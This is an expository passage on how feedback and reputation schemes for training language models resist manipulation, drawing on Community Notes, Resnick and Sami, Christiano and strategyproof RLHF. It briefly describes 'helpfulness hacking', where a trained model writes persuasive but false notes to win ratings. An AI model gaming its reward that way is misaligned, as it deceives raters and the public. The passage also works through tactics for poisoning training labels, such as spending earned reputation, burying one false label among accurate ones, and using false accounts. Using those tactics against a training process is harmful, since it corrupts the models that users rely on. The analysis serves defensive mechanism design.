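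The formula gives each rater two numbers, one for generosity and one for viewpoint, and neither measures accuracy. Community Notes also records how often a rater's verdicts match the status that notes eventually receive. This record is a reputation score that uses other people's ratings as the outcome, so, much like expectation-maximisation, it gives raters a reason to predict the verdict. But in Community Notes, the majority can't decide the verdict alone if its members all share one viewpoint.

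Li and colleagues propose training language models on these ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, calculate the note's expected score and use it as the reward. People would still rate every note before publication. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses the same name for training on citations, a much slower verdict from a different community.)

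They warn that a model trained this way may learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but false. Requiring agreement between camps doesn't prevent this if a note deceives both. The raters who approved the note would then match its final status, while the few who checked its sources and objected would not.

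## Providers who want to steer what the system learns

A truthful mechanism makes honesty the best way to earn a high score, but a provider who cares about the trained policy values the score only as a way to influence that policy. A restaurant owner who rates a model's dinner recommendations may accept some loss of reputation if his ratings lead the model to recommend his restaurant.

Hao and Duan (2024) had in mind providers who want to steer what the system learns, but the labeler in their model cares only about the sum of his weights. He would be just as happy if the system learned the opposite of what he prefers, as long as that sum was high.

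A provider who wants to influence the label may accept a lower weight to do so. In the first section's example, Carl had a share of one third, believed 0.7 and reported 1, which moved the combined report by 0.1. Under Hao and Duan's update with α = 0.053, this lie lowers his expected weight by about 0.5%. Hao and Duan prove only that the loss from lying is above zero. Whether Carl accepts it depends on how much he cares about the label, which the system can't observe.

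Carl wants the system to adopt his honest belief, so a larger share would make him exaggerate less. With a share of 0.9, he could bring the combined report to 0.7 by reporting 0.72. But a provider who wants the system to learn something he knows is false becomes more dangerous as his share grows.

### Building a reputation and spending it

Suppose Emil has earned a share of 0.9 through honest work and then starts reporting the opposite of the truth in every round. He loses 1 each time, while everyone else loses 0.1. With α = 0.053, each round multiplies the ratio of his weight to the others' combined weight by 0.947 / 0.9947, or about 0.952. The ratio starts at 9, so his share stays above one half for 44 rounds.

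The damage lasts longer than that because the others' reports support the right answer only moderately. A loss of 0.1 means that they miss the outcome by 0.32. Emil therefore needs only a 27% share to keep the combined report on the wrong side of 0.5, which he does for 66 rounds. If rounds are weekly, the system trains the model on wrong labels for 15 months.

A larger step size stops him sooner but makes the shares depend more on luck. The last column of the table shows this for two honest critics who make unrelated mistakes and are both as good as Anna, right nine times in ten with reports of 0.9. It gives the luckier critic's share after 100 rounds if the gap between the two is typical (one standard deviation).

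| Step size α | Rounds until Emil's share is below one half | Rounds until the combined report favours the truth | Share of the luckier of two equal critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 45 | 66 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 16 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 90% |

With α = 0.5, luck alone can give one of two equally good critics the share that Emil had to earn.

A larger step size also makes a reputation quicker to build. Against four providers who lose 0.1 per round, even a perfect provider needs about 670 rounds to get from an equal share to 0.9 with α = 0.053, but only 70 with α = 0.5. He needs about ten honest rounds for each round of wrong labels in the first case and about 14 in the second, so the step size affects the length of the scheme much more than it affects this ratio.

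Emil can also give bad feedback in every round without losing reputation. Suppose each round has 20 prompts, one of them about a product he sells. The other providers lose 0.1 on every prompt. Emil loses 0.05 on 19 prompts and 1 on the prompt about his product, so his average loss is 0.0975. This is slightly lower than everyone else's, so his share never falls. The model learns the wrong answer about his product in every round, for as long as he likes. The regret doesn't reveal the problem either, because it compares the system's loss with that of the best provider in hindsight, who is Emil.

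### Making providers earn their influence first

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on other people's ratings, have faced this problem for much longer. On the news site Digg, a side market let people buy favourable votes. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose making raters earn their influence.

Their system predicts how much a particular user will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each may change the prediction. Once the user has rated the item, the system calculates whether each earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters gain credit for improving the prediction and lose credit for making it worse. The system limits each rater's effect on the next prediction so that the most damage he could do doesn't exceed his credit.

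Every account starts with a credit of c / F, where F is the number of false accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage they may do. For example, F = 1,000 and c = 10 give each account a credit of 0.01. Suppose the system measures damage by squared error and currently predicts 0.5. A newcomer who is sure that the user will like the item can raise the prediction only to 0.51, because if he is wrong, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.26, which uses up his credit. If he is right, his credit almost doubles, to 0.02. After eight correct ratings in a row, he has enough credit to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

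The drawback of this protection is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' first few ratings. But because credit grows by doubling, extra protection requires fairly few additional ratings. To withstand 100,000 false accounts instead of 1,000, the platform lowers the starting credit to 0.0001, and a perfect newcomer needs 15 correct ratings instead of eight. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system discards from each honest rater is at most of order ln(F / c), and that no system with the same protection can improve on this order in the worst case.

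They argue that attackers will lose interest once the possible damage is small. But the limit applies to net damage across all items. Emil could rate 19 items accurately and use the credit to mislead people about the twentieth. Overall, his ratings would still leave the user better off, or worse off by no more than the small starting allowance, so the limit works in this sense. But Emil still has a motive to mislead, because he profits from one item and doesn't care about the others.

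Resnick and Sami also note that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly. Like Hao and Duan's result, this applies to people who are building influence, not those using it. Resnick and Sami's limit covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating may mislead later predictions too, which they consider a serious threat because an attacker can often work out how the system will react. The same problem would matter for a language model, which may apply what it learned from one wrong label to many other questions.

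### New names and false identities

A provider who has lost a good reputation may be able to start over by opening another account. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this "whitewashing" and treats it as one of three strategic threats, along with dishonest or careless feedback and "sybil attacks", in which one person uses many false identities.

After 100 rounds of lying with α = 0.053, Emil's share is down to 6%, and each of the four other providers has 23%. If a new account starts with the same weight as each of theirs, Emil can abandon his account and return to 20% with a new one. If new accounts start with a tenth of that weight, he would get only 2.4%, so he has no reason to restart. However, the lower starting weight also means that honest newcomers, such as Dora in the earlier example, take longer to catch up.

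A low starting weight doesn't help if Emil can open many accounts. Ten accounts, each with a tenth of the weight, bring him back to 20%. The platform has to limit the combined influence of one person's accounts, as Resnick and Sami do by dividing a fixed allowance among F accounts.

This works only if the platform can limit F. Suppose an attacker opens 1,000 accounts that answer yes-or-no questions at random. On average, about one will be right ten times in a row, and the attacker can then use it to mislead the system. With a million accounts, one will probably be right about 20 times in a row. The more accounts the attacker can open, the longer the system must ignore everybody, because it can't distinguish a lucky guesser from an expert. Resnick and Sami prove that a system able to withstand unlimited false accounts would have to discard all information from honest raters.

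Identity checks are therefore part of the defence, and they are easier for a company that employs its feedback providers under contract than for one that learns from anonymous chatbot users.

### When no outcome can settle the question

So far, Emil has been lying about facts. Sensor data can settle a disagreement about whether Route A is congested, but not one about whether an assistant should be blunt or gentle. A platform that uses customers' choices as outcomes for such questions can penalise people for having unusual tastes.

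Suppose 70% of customers prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones. The platform has ten critics with the same mix of tastes, and each reports their own preference as 1 or 0. In every round, the outcome is one random customer's choice. The average loss is 0.3 for the seven critics in the majority and 0.7 for the three in the minority. With α = 0.053, the minority's combined share typically falls from 30% to 5% after 100 rounds and to 0.5% after 200.

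The weighting also makes the system's forecasts worse. The plain average of the reports was 0.7, which is exactly the proportion of customers who prefer blunt answers, and its expected loss is 0.21. After 100 rounds, the weighted average is about 0.95 and its expected loss is 0.27. The regret bound still holds, because it compares the system with the best single critic, who loses 0.3. (A median would have silenced the minority in the first round.)

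The critics could keep equal weights by all forecasting 0.7, but the platform would then have no reason to employ critics with different tastes.

If the only evidence is that a provider disagrees with the outcomes, no formula can distinguish carelessness or lying from an honest minority view. One solution is to build a system in which the difference doesn't matter.

### A guarantee for every group at once

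*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes such a system. Christiano later led the work on learning from comparisons that appears in the first section. In the paper's model, N users must repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another, or with a resource such as a restaurant or a film. Each interaction gives a user a payoff between −ρ and ρ, which is positive if the interaction was good and negative if it was bad. Only that user knows the payoff, and he may lie about it.

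In Christiano's main example, Alice can do Bob a favour that costs her 1 and brings him slightly more than 1 on average. The favour sometimes fails by chance. If Bob says he got nothing, other people can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did the favour, or Bob is lying.

Now choose any group of users who follow the rules of the system. The standard of comparison is the total payoff they would have had if they had known one another from the start and dealt only with one another. Christiano proves that their expected payoff falls short of this by at most an amount of order

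ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

over T rounds, however the other users behave. The bound holds for every such group at the same time, although the system never learns who belongs to which group. It requires some condition that keeps interactions fair, for example that users can pay each other or that both expect the same benefit.

If each user makes k = T / N decisions on average, each malicious user adds at most on the order of ρ × k^(2/3) to the group's total loss. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 100ρ for 1,000 decisions and 10,000ρ for a million, so the damage per decision falls from 0.1ρ to 0.01ρ. Christiano also proves that no system can reduce the damage below the order of ρ × k^(1/2), because honest users have to suffer some bad interactions before they can recognise who causes them.

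The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), emphasises that the system works even when most users are malicious. But a small honest group needs many more decisions before the bound becomes useful. Under the 2014 bound, if only one user in ten is honest, each honest user bears ten users' share of the loss. After 1,000 decisions, the bound is then 1,000ρ per honest user, which guarantees nothing. It takes a million decisions to bring the bound down to 0.1ρ per decision.

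The system can protect every group because it doesn't give each person a single score. It stores a number P for each pair of users, the probability that it will let them interact, and starts with P = 1 for everybody. After each round, a learning algorithm proposes how strongly to cut the pair apart (C) and how strongly to join them (J):

new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

For example, if C = 0.1 and J = 0.02, P falls from 0.8 to 0.724. So Emil's victims can lose contact with him while his accomplices keep dealing with him. People who like gentle answers can rely on one another even if most people find their ratings useless.

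Christiano's thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), applies the idea to systems that choose among several rules for making decisions. He had also studied this problem in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016). In each round, the system makes a decision for one user, who then reports the resulting loss. The goal is for each honest group to do nearly as well as if it had pooled its data and followed the single best rule for its members.

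A simple way to achieve this would be to run a separate copy of every rule for every possible group and let each copy learn only from its own group. The regret would stay manageable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of copies. For 50 users there are about 10¹⁵ groups, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 35. Running so many copies would take too much computing time, however, so Christiano again replaces the list of groups with a table of numbers for pairs of users.

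The extra regret per honest user is then roughly

√(decisions per user × fraction of users who are manipulative)

again without constant factors. If 10% of users are manipulative, this is about 3.2 after 100 decisions, or 0.03 per decision. For a user's first decision it is 0.32, which offers little protection. Christiano gets a much better bound if the system knows who is connected to whom, for instance through a social network. The relevant fraction is then the proportion of honest users' connections that lead to manipulative ones. If this is 0.1%, the extra regret for the first decision is only 0.03. It also makes false accounts less useful, since a thousand of them can befriend one another without changing this fraction. They have to win over honest people.

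Christiano points out that "honest" has no special meaning in the mathematics. The "honest" group can consist of people who tell the truth or people who happen to have similar tastes. The system therefore treats a liar and a member of a minority the same way, and neither can do the majority much harm.

Three limitations make the result hard to apply to paid critics. The 2014 system relies on users having verifiable identities, since it would otherwise have to absorb the harm from each false account separately. Christiano also says that his protocol isn't incentive-compatible for honest users. The group does well if its members follow the rules, but an individual might do better by breaking them. Most importantly, the users in his models receive the decisions their own feedback helps improve, and the system can decide differently for different people. That suits a personalised assistant, but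 not a single model that a company trains with a few critics and then sells to everyone.

### One policy for everybody

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study critics who must all share one policy. They contrast their work with Hao and Duan's, arguing that people care about what the trained system does, not about intermediate estimates. Each critic compares a fixed set of responses once, so nobody can build a reputation. A critic may misreport his preferences if this leads to a policy he likes better. A method is strategyproof if he can never gain by misreporting.

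In the model, every response has measurable features, and each critic gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average value to all critics. One example has two responses and two critics, here called Carl and Anna. Carl values only brevity, and Anna values only thoroughness. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on thoroughness.

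| | Value to Carl | Value to Anna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| A, if Carl pretends to dislike thoroughness | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, if Carl pretends to dislike thoroughness | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |

If both answer honestly, the system chooses A. But Carl can answer as if he gave a weight of 0.6 to brevity and −0.8 to thoroughness. The system then chooses B, which is better for him and worthless to Anna.

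Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are open to such manipulation. They prove that, under one of these methods, a single dishonest provider can make the policy almost worthless even if everyone else is honest. The provider does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including the provider.

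They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method produces a policy with at most 1/N of the best possible average value. The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

Both kinds of rule can lead to very poor choices. Suppose the rule always follows Carl, one of five critics. He values one response at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The system chooses the first, which has an average value of 0.2, even though the second averages almost 1. If the rule instead always chooses between the same two responses, both may be useless to everybody. More data can't help, because the problem remains even if the system has everyone's exact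 reports.

This result applies to the worst case, and a strategyproof method may do well when critics mostly agree. It also applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences and policies, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a restriction under which a better method exists.

### Taking the median of what people want

Their method works in three steps.

1. The system estimates each critic's feature weights from his comparisons, together with a range of plausible values.
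2. For each feature, it takes the median of the critics' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, it considers every median that the plausible values allow.
3. It chooses the policy that does best if the least favourable of these medians is correct.

The method assumes that a policy can set every feature independently of the others. If so, and if the estimates are exact, the system uses a feature as much as possible when its median weight is positive and as little as possible when it is negative. In effect, the critics take a majority vote on each feature. Carl can't gain by exaggerating, because a weight of 1 counts as one vote in favour, just like a weight of 0.1. He can't gain by pretending to dislike thoroughness either, because that vote has no effect on brevity.

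With real estimates, the method is only approximately strategyproof. If there are d features and each critic makes n comparisons, the most he can gain by lying is of order √(d / n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when his comparisons cover the possible policies badly. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the incentive to lie. The policy's average value falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

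√(d / N) + N × √(d / n)

where the second term again contains a factor for coverage. A larger panel reduces the first term but increases the second. If the platform doubles the number of critics, it needs four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term the same.

A majority vote doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose three of five critics slightly prefer short answers and give length a weight of −0.1, while two strongly prefer long answers and give it a weight of 1. The median is −0.1, so the model writes short answers, although the average weight of 0.34 favors long ones. The first term in the bound shrinks with N only if the median approaches the average as the group grows, which doesn't happen if the whole population is as lopsided as these five critics.

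The assumption about features is also hard to satisfy. It fails in the example with Carl and Anna, where a response can only be shorter if it is less thorough. Language models often face such trade-offs, since an answer usually can't be both very short and complete.

The method gives every critic one vote regardless of accuracy, so it doesn't use reputation. Combining it with reputation scores isn't straightforward, because in a weighted median a provider with more than half of the total weight decides the result alone. Emil, with his share of 0.9, would have even more control than under a weighted average.

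### Paying people for the harm they prevent or cause

Payments can succeed where strategyproof methods without money fail, because the system can charge a provider for moving the result toward what he prefers. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, many payment schemes for human feedback extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory. In its usual form, each person pays an amount equal to the loss his participation causes the others.

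In the example with two critics, suppose the values are in dollars. If both are honest, the system chooses A. Carl pays nothing, because the system would have chosen A without him too. Anna pays $0.25, because without her the system would have chosen B, which is worth $0.25 more to Carl. If Carl lies to get B, he gains $0.25 but pays the $0.50 that A was worth to Anna, so he does better by telling the truth.

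Hao and Duan object that payments are complicated to bill and would be expensive to settle for every question when the workers are users of a mobile app. They also point out that existing schemes mostly collect preferences once and don't consider people who interact with the system for months. Critics also expect to earn money for their work, so a platform would probably have to deduct the charge from their fee.

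The charge also covers only what the other critics lose. If Emil gets a model to recommend his product to a million customers, the customers' losses count only if a critic reports them as his own.
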